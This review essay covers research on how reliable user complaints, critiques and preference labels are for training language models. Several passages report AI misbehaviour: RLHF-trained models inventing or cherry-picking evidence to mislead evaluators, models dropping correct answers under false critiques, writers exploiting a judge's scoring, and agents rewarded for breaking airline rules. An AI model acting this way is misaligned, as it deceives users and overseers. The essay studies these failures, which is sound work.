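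Developers should not necessarily want more of the answers that users praise. Praise for a harmful answer can be sincere, and even accurate, because the user got what they wanted. When Liu and colleagues trained models to favour praised answers and avoid those that drew complaints, results were mixed. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data. Mistral-7B, which started with a much lower score, improved.

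### Refining the old answer or writing a new one

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that somebody complained. They took 1,000 complaints from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request. For one answer, the refinement, they gave it the user's request, the original answer and the complaint, and for the other, the fresh answer, only the request. A reward model scored both.

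When the reward model was given the complaint, it scored the refinement higher in 48% of the LMSYS cases and 44% of the WildChat cases, so the complaint gave the refinement no advantage. When it was given only the request, the figures were 19% and 9%. The refinements had evidently responded to the complaints, but in ways that lowered their scores when the complaints were left out. For example, a user might ask for a wedding toast and then complain that it doesn't rhyme. A rhyming toast is what this user wanted, but it is an odd response to the original request.

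The comparison also put the refinements at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini was given an older model's answer when it wrote them and may have kept some of that answer's faults, while the fresh answers were written without a draft. The result therefore combines the effect of the complaint with the effect of the draft.

The researchers next trained two models on 20,000 answers of each kind and had GPT-4 score them on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench's requests are more than five times as long. Higher scores are better on both:

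| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, fresh answers | MT-Bench, refinements | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Refinements gave better results on the short questions in three of the four cases, and worse on the long ones in all four. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants. A refinement meets a wish the user had not yet expressed, so a model trained on refinements learns to guess at unstated wishes. Guessing may help with a short, vague question, but it can lead the model away from detailed instructions.

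### The reply: errors planted on purpose

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are useful and that automatic judges fail to recognise the resulting improvement. To avoid the problem with the poor draft, they have a model revise the same flawed answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it.

In the first experiment, the researchers took 500 difficult requests, such as programming and mathematics problems, with answers from o3, a strong OpenAI model. Gemini 3 Flash made four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with one type of error: reversing cause and effect, removing a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting a logical condition. In one of the paper's examples, a database command that should delete only inactive users is missing that condition,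 so it deletes all users.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three comments on each error in the style of a hurried user. One said only that the answer was wrong, one said what was wrong, and one said how to fix it, which correspond to detection, diagnosis and prescription. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the answers. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error:

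| Comment | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" (detection) | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong (diagnosis) | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it (prescription) | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The small model's figures are uncertain, because the paper's text gives 42.7% with no comment and 77.9% with the full correction. The researchers also tried the two less detailed comments on only some of the answers. Still, knowing only that the answer was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of the full correction. A user who notices a problem but can't diagnose it may therefore be able to help.

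But all these comments came from the model that had inserted the error, so they were correct by design. A real user may type "wrong" under a correct answer. The experiment measures how much a correct comment helps, but it doesn't measure how often users write one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged pairs of revisions without seeing the comments. In 205 cases, the large model had fixed the error only when it had the full correction, so the judge should have preferred that version. The judge chose the corrected version 54.6% of the time, chose the version with the error 39.0% of the time, and called the rest ties. It chose the corrected version in 80.8% of the small model's 574 such cases.

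The judge could detect these errors when it compared o3's original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, and it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Other differences must have outweighed the error in the revisions. Models revising without a comment made more changes to style, such as formatting, and the judge apparently rewarded those changes. Similarly, a confident tone seems to have kept crowd workers from noticing false statements.

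This part of the reply is convincing because the researchers knew which answer was right. It undermines comparisons like the one by Liu and colleagues, which also relied on an automatic judge. But the problem is not universal. In a smaller trial with a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the corrected answer 95.2% of the time.

### The reply: real complaints

For the second experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted complaints from ShareLM, a set of public conversation datasets. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each complaint would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and it labeled 47.9% as ones that would. In the paper's example of a complaint that would not, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A human reviewer checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86.1%.

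The researchers used 1,000 of the complaints that passed this filter. The large model's revisions resolved the issue 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. The small model's resolved it 26% of the time without the complaint and 53% with it. Yet the judge preferred the large model's revisions written without the complaint, by 55.4% to 32.5%. When only the revision written with the complaint resolved the issue, the judge preferred that revision in 34.0% of cases for the large model and 54.0% for the small one.

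These figures are much weaker evidence than those for planted errors. "Resolved" means that the revision did what the complaint asked, not that the complaint was right. If a user wrongly objects to a correct date and the model changes it, the issue counts as resolved, and a judge who prefers the answer with the correct date counts as mistaken. The researchers call the measure an approximation for this reason. Their filter was meant to select feedback that identifies real errors or missing information, so it may have removed some false complaints, but nobody checked the complaints against the facts.

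A low score for the judge could mean that the judge was poor, that many complaints were mistaken, or that following a complaint made the answer worse in some other way. Even a perfect judge would score 34% if about two-thirds of the revisions that followed complaints were worse. That is probably too pessimistic about users, but the experiment can't rule it out. The researchers tried having people compare the revisions, but found the answers too long and the subjects too varied for people to do it reliably.

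It was also hard to tell whether a revision had resolved a complaint. When a person checked the automatic verdicts, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real complaints, near the bottom of the "fair" range. A complaint like "this isn't what I meant" leaves much more room for interpretation than a planted error, which has a definite correction. The rise from 70% to 89% may be real, but the measure used to calculate it is unreliable.

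Some of the judge's apparent bias also comes from missing information. It was given the request but not the complaint, so it couldn't credit an answer for meeting a wish expressed only in the complaint. Liu and colleagues' reward model rated refinements much higher when it was given the complaint. But a judge given the complaint may also reward an answer for following it when the complaint is false.

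The reply also leaves the training results largely unexplained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train any models, although they expect their findings to hold in training. A general bias against feedback would not explain why GPT-4 gave models trained on refinements higher scores on MT-Bench and lower ones on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did find that judges do worse on problems they can't solve themselves, which might account for a difference between easy and hard benchmarks. Settling the matter would require answers that people or programs can check.

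### Other results from user conversations

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* and got a better result from refinements than Liu and colleagues did. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer refinements over the answers they replaced. After reading each user's earlier conversations, OpenAI's o3 preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a second model trained on fresh answers. On two standard benchmarks, which don't involve a particular user, its lead over the second model was only 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points, though the 0.5-point lead was 7.5 points before correcting for answer length.

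The complaints more likely helped by revealing what users wanted than by diagnosing faults in the model's answers. The researchers kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. The users had therefore never seen the answers that their complaints were used to improve, and could have diagnosed those answers' faults only by coincidence.

The gains also depended heavily on filtering. The researchers discarded any refinement that a reward model scored below the answer it replaced, along with other low-quality examples. Training on the filtered data raised the model's scores by 23.4 points in the evaluation based on users and 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. Without the filter, the gains were only 2.5 and 3.3 points. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the conversations, including harmful feedback and complaints that contradict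 the user's earlier request.

They also report that feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The feedback consisted of complaints from simulated users who were told which step of a solution human annotators had marked as wrong, so the complaints, like the comments on planted errors, were reliable because of how the researchers made them.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarise what dissatisfied WildChat users had wanted and to write new answers accordingly. Training on these answers raised the score of Phi 3, a small model, from 15.4% to 32.4% on a benchmark of technical requests. Training on GPT-4's answers to standard prompts, with no user feedback, gave 30.5%, so most of the gain came from learning from GPT-4. As a judge, GPT-4 often gave higher ratings to answers written without the user's preferences in mind, unless it was given those preferences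 as a checklist. This supports the view that a judge needs information about what the user wanted.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the user's next message without writing a new answer. The model calculates how likely it was to write each token of an answer, first normally and then with the user's next message in view. Each token receives the score

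A = log π(yₜ | x, o, y₍<t₎) − log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where x is the conversation so far, y the answer and o the next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, receives a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in view, the model finds the extra words less likely, so A is negative and training discourages them. If the next message is about something else, A stays close to zero.

A false complaint can work in the same way if the model treats it as correct. If the model is confident enough to disregard the user, the complaint has little effect. The method therefore depends on the model's ability to tell good complaints from bad ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method alone can't distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

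In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback improved slightly on all five measures. For example, its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. When the model was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the selected conversations gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. These losses are small, but they occurred on prompts where correctness matters more than pleasing the user.

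### What users want and what they know

No expert can overrule a user about what they wanted, such as a vegan recipe. But users may misidentify what bothered them about an answer, like the reader who called the treaty answer "too wordy". Users are also authorities only on their own requests, and about half of the complaints from ShareLM did not apply to other users. Complaints that don't generalize are most useful for adapting a model to one person. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, 200 exchanges were enough for the adapted model to beat the original more than 95% of the time by one user's standards.

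Users can be wrong about facts. Someone who types "no, it was 1921" may have looked up the date or may be misremembering it. None of these studies measured how often real users' factual complaints are right. This is a serious gap, because Shi and colleagues found that factual errors were among dissatisfied users' main complaints.

Users sometimes have evidence that a paid rater lacks. For example, a programmer who has run the model's code knows whether it crashed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined how much this kind of evidence matters. In its experiments, small language models worked for simulated users during the day and trained each night on the attempts that the users seemed to approve. A separate model judged approval from the users' reactions.

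In an online shop, the simulated customer always knew whether the purchase was right, and the main danger was misreading politeness. In one version, the reader took remarks like "thank you so much for trying" as approval of the result, and three of five models almost stopped buying anything after training on these misread failures on the first night. A better reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five models close to the level of a model trained on true outcomes. Their performance then declined, for reasons that remain unclear.

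In a customer-service test, the customer could not see the database that showed whether the agent had done the job. The reader generally understood the customers correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it approved, the agent had failed and the customer had sincerely thanked it anyway. The larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. A version trained only on true successes also declined, to 13%, so mistaken thanks don't explain the whole drop. Kongsilp ran only three models under each condition, and both the models and the customers were artificial, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often real customers are wrong.

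Before any training, airline customers in this test clearly approved of the agent's work after 30% of failed tasks but only 6% of successful ones. Some airline tasks required the agent to refuse the request, so customers may have thanked it for breaking the airline's rules and been less pleased when it followed them. Those thanks would reliably show what the customers wanted, but training on them would teach the agent to break the rules more often.

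## How much do mistaken comments damage training?

Mistaken comments do more damage when they are wrong in the same way, because their errors accumulate instead of largely canceling out, and this matters more than how many comments are wrong.

### Scattered and shared errors

Suppose nine raters each choose between two diagnoses of the bad treaty answer, "too wordy" and "the year is wrong", and the developer goes with the majority. If each rater is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least five are right is

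P = Σ C(9, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of nine. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because length is easier to notice than a wrong year, the majority is right about 10% of the time. Adding raters makes both results more extreme. With 99 raters, the majority would be right about 98% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second.

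The second case can go unnoticed when raters' average accuracy is respectable. Suppose half the answers are easy and half are hard, and raters are right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% of the time on the hard ones. A single rater is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of nine raters is almost always right on the easy answers but right only 10% of the time on the hard ones, so it is right 55% of the time overall, less often than a single rater.

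Mistaken comments do less damage when raters write freely than when they choose between two diagnoses, because raters can be wrong in many ways. If 30% of comments correctly point out a wrong year and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten mistaken complaints, the year is still the most common complaint, since each of the others makes up only 7%. A mistaken complaint would overtake it only if many raters made the same one, which is a risk with familiar complaints like length.

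Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared error among language models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes:

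n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18, so the nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise n_eff above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Human annotators did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset. But the "right" answer to each item was the one most of 100 annotators chose, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct. The human figures therefore leave out these shared mistakes, which would do the most damage in training.

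### Swapping preference labels

Wu, who ran the choice blindness experiment on chatbot raters, also measured how much label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion.

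A reward model's margin measures how strongly it has learned to prefer the chosen response. It is how much higher the model scores that response than the rejected one, on average, in comparisons it has not seen. According to a curve fitted to the results, swapping 16.3% of the labels halves DeBERTa's margin, and swapping 32.6% halves Gemma's. Accuracy, the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

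Accuracy is so insensitive because it records which response scores higher but not by how much. Suppose people would choose response A over response B 95% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a lead of 2.9 points. If 20% of the labels are then swapped, A wins 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77% of the time, which is a lead of only 1.2 points. The lead has shrunk by more than half, but A is still ahead, so the model still gets this pair right.

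The lost margin made the reward models less useful for choosing responses. Wu had them pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored their picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection helped, and with 50% swapped it was no better than picking at random. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen apparently steady progress.

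Swapping half of the labels leaves no information in them, but the model trained on them tended to score longer responses higher (rank correlation 0.39).

Errors on close calls did the most harm. Wu swapped either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close calls nearly destroyed the signal. DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the clearest pairs. Wu attributes this to reward models learning mostly from close calls. Each label changes the scores in proportion to its distance from the model's prediction, so a correct label to which the model already gave a 95% probability has a tenth of the effect of a label on an even pair. This can't be the whole explanation, because a *swapped* label on a clear pair is the furthest from the model's prediction and should have the largest effect. The result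 is unwelcome because close calls also seem to be the easiest choices to swap unnoticed. Wu found that language-model judges more often accepted a false statement about which response they had chosen when their preference had been weak, and Grassi and colleagues found a similar pattern in people choosing between photographs.

Both reward models were small. Developers typically use models with 7 billion parameters or more, which may be less affected by errors, as Gemma was compared with DeBERTa. Wu also estimates that 10% to 15% of the dataset was already wrong before the swaps.

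These thresholds apply to preference labels, not comments. A swapped label is the exact opposite of the truth, whereas a mistaken comment often accompanies a correct label and is wrong only about the reason. The nearest equivalent to a swapped label is in Text2Grad, where a false comment reverses the sign of the score on particular words. As with labels, checking only a judge's verdicts can probably miss most of the damage, and mistakes concentrated on hard cases probably do more harm than the same number spread at random. Wu's main experiment swapped labels at random, so it may overstate how well training tolerates raters' mistaken comments if those mistakes follow a pattern.

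### Revising after a false critique

Methods like ILF train on revised answers, so a mistaken comment does harm there only if the model that revises the answer follows it. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, tested how often models do. A model answered science questions, and a second copy of it then attacked the correct answers, inventing studies and statistics where necessary. The first copy had instructions to assess the critique critically and change its answer only if the critique warranted it. The share of correct answers that each model gave up follows from its accuracy before and after:

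| Model | School-level questions (ARC-Challenge) | Graduate-level questions (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 58% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 15% |

OpenAI trained o3-mini and o4-mini to reason step by step before answering, which seems to have protected them from false critiques, though less so on hard questions. Even when the critic only expressed doubt and gave no argument, GPT-4o's accuracy on the school-level questions fell from 96.5% to 76.0%.

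Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comments, and 100 of them wrongly criticize a correct answer. About 45 of those 100 would lead to a wrong revision at GPT-4o's rate on school-level questions, and about three would at o4-mini's rate. On graduate-level questions, the numbers would be 58 and 15. For code, unit tests would catch many of these wrong revisions before training, but most subjects have no such test.

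In several experiments from 2026, a simulated user challenged an answer without giving evidence, much as real users do when they type "that's wrong". *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that two small models gave up about 42% of their right answers when challenged and corrected only 13% of their wrong ones. Larger models are better at telling valid challenges from mistaken ones. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the smallest models were three to five times as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were about equally likely to do either, and a 14-billion-parameter model was 0.7 times as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, although the estimates for the larger models are imprecise.

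Equal rates can still mean a large loss. If a model is right on a share A of questions, abandons a share v of its right answers when challenged and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, challenging every answer changes its accuracy by

(1 − A) · c − A · v

If a model that is right 80% of the time corrects 20% of its wrong answers when challenged and abandons 20% of its right ones, it gains 4 percentage points of accuracy and loses 16. Real users presumably challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, which would improve the balance. Letting the model think also helps. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that challenging the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model left its accuracy unchanged or slightly lower when its replies were limited to 96 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

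Some training makes models more vulnerable to false complaints. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. Depending on the stage of training, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The complaints lowered overall accuracy most after preference optimisation, by about 9 points, compared with 3 to 4 points at the first stage. The paper concludes that the model treated the complaint as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence about whether the answer was correct.

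A false complaint can also make a model abandon a correct answer without adopting the user's mistake. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user insisted on a wrong answer although the model had complete evidence for the right one. OpenAI's gpt-oss had answered 468 questions correctly without this pressure, but failed on 67 of them with it. It accepted the user's answer in only 19 of those cases and declined to answer in 34, so a developer who searched the revisions for the user's error would miss most of the failures.

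A complaint also has more influence when the model is less sure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models and found that challenges had several times as much effect on questions where the model was close to undecided. If the same holds for revisions that feed into training, mistaken comments will have the most influence on close calls, where Wu's swapped labels also did the most harm.

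Making models more resistant to feedback would not solve the problem. Models already fail to use some good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), they sometimes kept wrong answers despite critiques written with access to the right one. According to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), training a model to resist unsupported complaints can make it worse at revising its answers when a user supplies real evidence.

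Templates or models produced the false critiques in these experiments. *Who Flips?* (2026), which tested wrong counterarguments against correct answers, cautions that human-written ones might have a different effect. The experiments also did not train a model on the revised answers, so they show how easily a mistaken comment can spoil a training example, but not how many spoiled examples it takes to harm the trained model.

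### Training a judge on feedback or on scores

Training a language model favours outputs that its judge overrates, so these outputs can become common even if the judge rarely makes mistakes. This problem is called over-optimisation, and it causes the judge's scores to keep rising while the quality of the output falls. If written feedback makes a judge harder to exploit, it might be worth collecting even when some of it is wrong.

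*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compares judges trained with and without written feedback on short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each story before scoring it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learned to imitate this expert and then served as the judge while another copy of Qwen3-8B learned to write stories. Every few hundred steps, the researchers collected assessments of the latest stories and updated the judge.

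When the judge learned only from the scores, the writer began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. A judge that learned from the same number of full assessments held up much better, and the writer improved as much with it as when Opus scored every story directly. In a smaller experiment, a judge that learned only from the written feedback did as well as one that also had the scores, and with each the writer achieved about 80% of that improvement.

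The judge trained on full assessments wrote out its reasoning before scoring, while the judge trained on scores produced only a number, so some of the advantage may come from reasoning and not from what the feedback said. But reasoning alone was not enough. An untrained Qwen3-8B judge that also reasoned about each story achieved only 8% of the possible improvement. Ye and Benton made this comparison only for story writing and ran each method once or twice.

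The result shows what good comments can do, since the "expert" was a far stronger model than the judge it taught. Opus also reasoned before giving each score, so the reasons in its comments probably influenced the score. An untrained rater may give a reason that didn't influence their choice, and a judge would learn less from it. Ye and Benton did not test mistaken feedback, so it is unknown how many errors an untrained rater could make before the advantage disappeared.

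### A disputed result from 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that flawed human judgement can teach a model to mislead, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using reward models built from human judgements. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people who check code tend to write only a few simple tests. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. These time limits did not apply to the human judgements used in training.

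Training barely improved the outputs' correctness, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. The share of wrong answers about stories that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. For wrong programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programs had become harder to read. The evaluators were more skilled than typical untrained raters, who might have done worse.

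However, the set-up had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and accept that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading answers.

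In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues defend using a reward model that could not see the story. They argue that real raters also lack the time to check a long source. That fairly describes many untrained raters, but they can usually look at some of the source or search for a fact, which the reward model could not do. The rerun suggests that a judge without the relevant information mainly prevents a model from learning to answer correctly. It remains unclear whether such a judge also teaches the model to mislead people.

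## What makes comments from untrained people more reliable?

Untrained raters often lack the information they need to judge a model's output well, and feedback given without it does little to improve the model. Developers can supply some of this information by designing the task well and giving raters criteria to apply, or they can ask less of raters. Many of these remedies are common practice, but few studies have compared comments made with and without them.

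### One fault at a time

In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, Ling and Fidler (2017) had Mechanical Turk workers correct a model's photo captions. If a caption called a dog a cat, the worker marked that something should be replaced, wrote a sentence such as "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat", and classified the mistake as a wrong object. The worker then highlighted "a cat" and typed the correction. Workers could highlight words in only one phrase, so each comment dealt with a single mistake.

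The workers' comments were usually specific. Of the 2,999 that asked for a replacement, 89% contained the wrong word and 89% contained the right one. Workers were less precise about omissions and named the missing word in 74% of 334 cases. These figures don't measure whether the corrections were accurate, but accurate corrections were easy to make because anyone can see whether a photograph contains a dog.

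Ling and Fidler argue that describing one mistake at a time gives the strongest training signal, but they didn't compare these comments with unrestricted ones. They did test whether classifying the mistake helps. A small model that used the comments to judge each phrase of a new caption was right 74.7% of the time when it was given the type of mistake and 73.3% when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the comments to training on corrected captions raised the captioning model's score by less than one point, from about 105 to about 106.

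A comment that names a single fault is easier to check. A comment with three complaints may be right about only two, so a checker can neither accept nor reject it as a whole.

*Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) also limits each critique to one flaw, the most serious one in a model's explanation of its answer. The critique must locate the flaw, assign it to one of eight categories, such as "incorrect information", and suggest a correction. It can also report no flaw, an option Scheurer and colleagues' annotators didn't have. But GPT-4 wrote the critiques, so the dataset doesn't show whether the format helps people write them.

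### Showing the correct answer

*Shepherd* gave annotators a correct answer alongside the one under review to help them find errors. It discarded examples if annotators reported that the "correct" answer was wrong or that the material was too complex to judge. Providing a correct answer seems a sensible way to make up for missing knowledge, since a rater who doesn't know when a treaty was signed can compare the dates in the two answers. But the annotators were a vendor's expert reviewers, and the paper reports no comparison with annotators who worked without the correct answer.

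A reference answer could also mislead untrained raters. Two good answers to the same question can differ in many ways, and a rater who can't tell which differences matter may report all of them as faults. The method also works only for questions that already have a trusted answer, and a developer may not need human comments on those questions.

### Checklists and rubrics

Researchers have tested lists of criteria more thoroughly, mostly on visual design. In *Structuring, Aggregating, and Evaluating Crowdsourced Design Critique*, Luther, Tolentino and colleagues (2015) first asked three Mechanical Turk workers for free-form comments on eight designs. Only 5 of the 65 comments identified a specific problem, connected it to a general standard and suggested what to do. Giving other workers separate boxes for the problem and the reason didn't fix this.

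The researchers then wrote 70 statements, such as "Too much text", most of them with a suggested remedy, and had workers select the ones that applied. Comments made this way are always well written, but they can still be wrong. Fourteen workers judged three posters, selecting about four statements each per poster. Together they found 60%, 55% and 45% of the issues that at least one of three professional designers had selected. Random selections of about the same size included 57%, 52% and 30% of those issues.

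Random selection does well because fourteen random sets of four statements will include about 56% of any list drawn from the 70. The workers' selections were better than random ones mainly because they included fewer statements that no expert had chosen. The experts are also a weak standard because they hardly agreed with one another (kappa between −0.05 and 0.20).

Yuan, Luther and colleagues (2016), in *Almost an Expert*, compared novices and experts directly. Fifteen design students submitted drafts of a weather display. Twelve experts, who had both a design degree and professional experience, and 24 novices commented on them. The researchers randomly gave some commenters a rubric, a list of design principles written by the course's instructors. The students then rated each comment's helpfulness from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it:

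| Commenters | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.74 | 6.65 |
| Experts | 6.83 | 7.02 |

The rubric raised the novices' ratings by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to twice that. Novices with the rubric did not differ significantly from experts without it, although the experts could still have been ahead by as much as 1.28 points. The rubric's effects on novices and experts also appeared to differ, but this could be due to chance.

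*Ask Me or Tell Me?* (2021) cites this experiment as evidence that well-structured crowd feedback can be as effective as expert feedback, but the students rated only how helpful the comments seemed. Each rubric-based comment they saw also began with a sentence from the instructors. One began with a principle about choosing colours and type, and the novice added only that the white grid should be darker. The student gave this comment a 10, but the instructors' sentence may account for part of that score. The instructors' rubric also closely matched the one used for grading.

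Friendly comments received higher ratings too. The correlation between a commenter's positive tone and their average rating was 0.66, about the same as for specific wording (0.63). One student said that praise was fun to receive but not helpful. However, *Commenting on Writing* (Cho, Schunn and Charney, 2006) found that undergraduates considered praise helpful, along with comments that suggested specific changes. A language model doesn't need encouragement, but developers who reward raters for comments that seem helpful may be rewarding them for politeness.

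The rubric did less to help novices justify their comments. Yuan and colleagues informally examined the comments that students had rated 9 or 10. About half of the comments from experts without the rubric gave a strong justification, compared with about 20% of the comments from novices with it. Most of the other novice comments gave a weak justification, such as that a change would look "more natural and polished".

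### Did the work improve?

A better test of comments is whether the work improves after someone acts on them. Luther and colleagues ran a poster contest in which crowd workers used the checklist to comment on nine designers' work, while nine other designers received only a sentence of encouragement. The designers who received comments said they had noticed more problems that they would otherwise have missed. However, independent raters who compared each designer's first and final posters, without knowing which was which, found no significant difference in improvement between the groups. With only 18 designers, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

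Evidence from student writing is somewhat more encouraging. Cho and colleagues cite an experiment in which an expert's assessments suggested that drafts improved more after comments from several classmates than after comments from one subject expert. Unlike typical crowd workers, though, classmates know the assignment and have attempted it themselves. In *Hardhats and Bungaloos* (2021), Oppenlaender, Lucero and colleagues asked 106 students to compare design feedback from crowd workers with feedback from their classmates. The students considered the crowd workers' feedback inferior in several ways.

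Krause, Garncarz and colleagues point out in *Critique style guide* that rubrics also need experts to write them and may not transfer from one kind of design to another. A chatbot answers questions on almost every subject, so its developer would need either many rubrics or very general ones. Like NVIDIA's guidelines, a rubric may also give raters reasons that had no influence on their choice.

### Feedback to the raters

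Raters can also improve if someone tells them what they are doing wrong. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year. The annotators talked with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, and corrected its answers. Seven worked in-house and could message and meet the researchers. Another 40 worked for an outside company and received feedback only through an intermediary. Reviewers accepted 87% of the in-house group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's.

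This gap is weak evidence that direct contact helps, because the in-house annotators also generally had more experience, were paid by the hour rather than per accepted conversation, and reviewed both groups' work themselves. All the annotators were also professionals, and they wrote conversations, not critiques.

In a pilot, both groups asked questions that were too easy, so the chatbot's answers seldom needed correction. The in-house group corrected roughly 41% of the answers and the outside group 28%. After the researchers gave feedback and added automatic hints to the software, these figures rose to about 92% and 71%, even though the outside group received its feedback second-hand. The outside group's later figure is inflated, however, because its company had already rejected 309 of 800 conversations.

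Practice without direct feedback didn't always correct mistakes. Of ten outside annotators who had written more than 100 conversations, three still described the steps of the task in the wrong order. All seven in-house annotators described them correctly.

### Are audiences good at spotting problems and poor at explaining them?

The evidence supports asking untrained people only what they noticed and where, though not quite for the reason Neil Gaiman gives, which is that readers are usually right that something is wrong but wrong about what it is.

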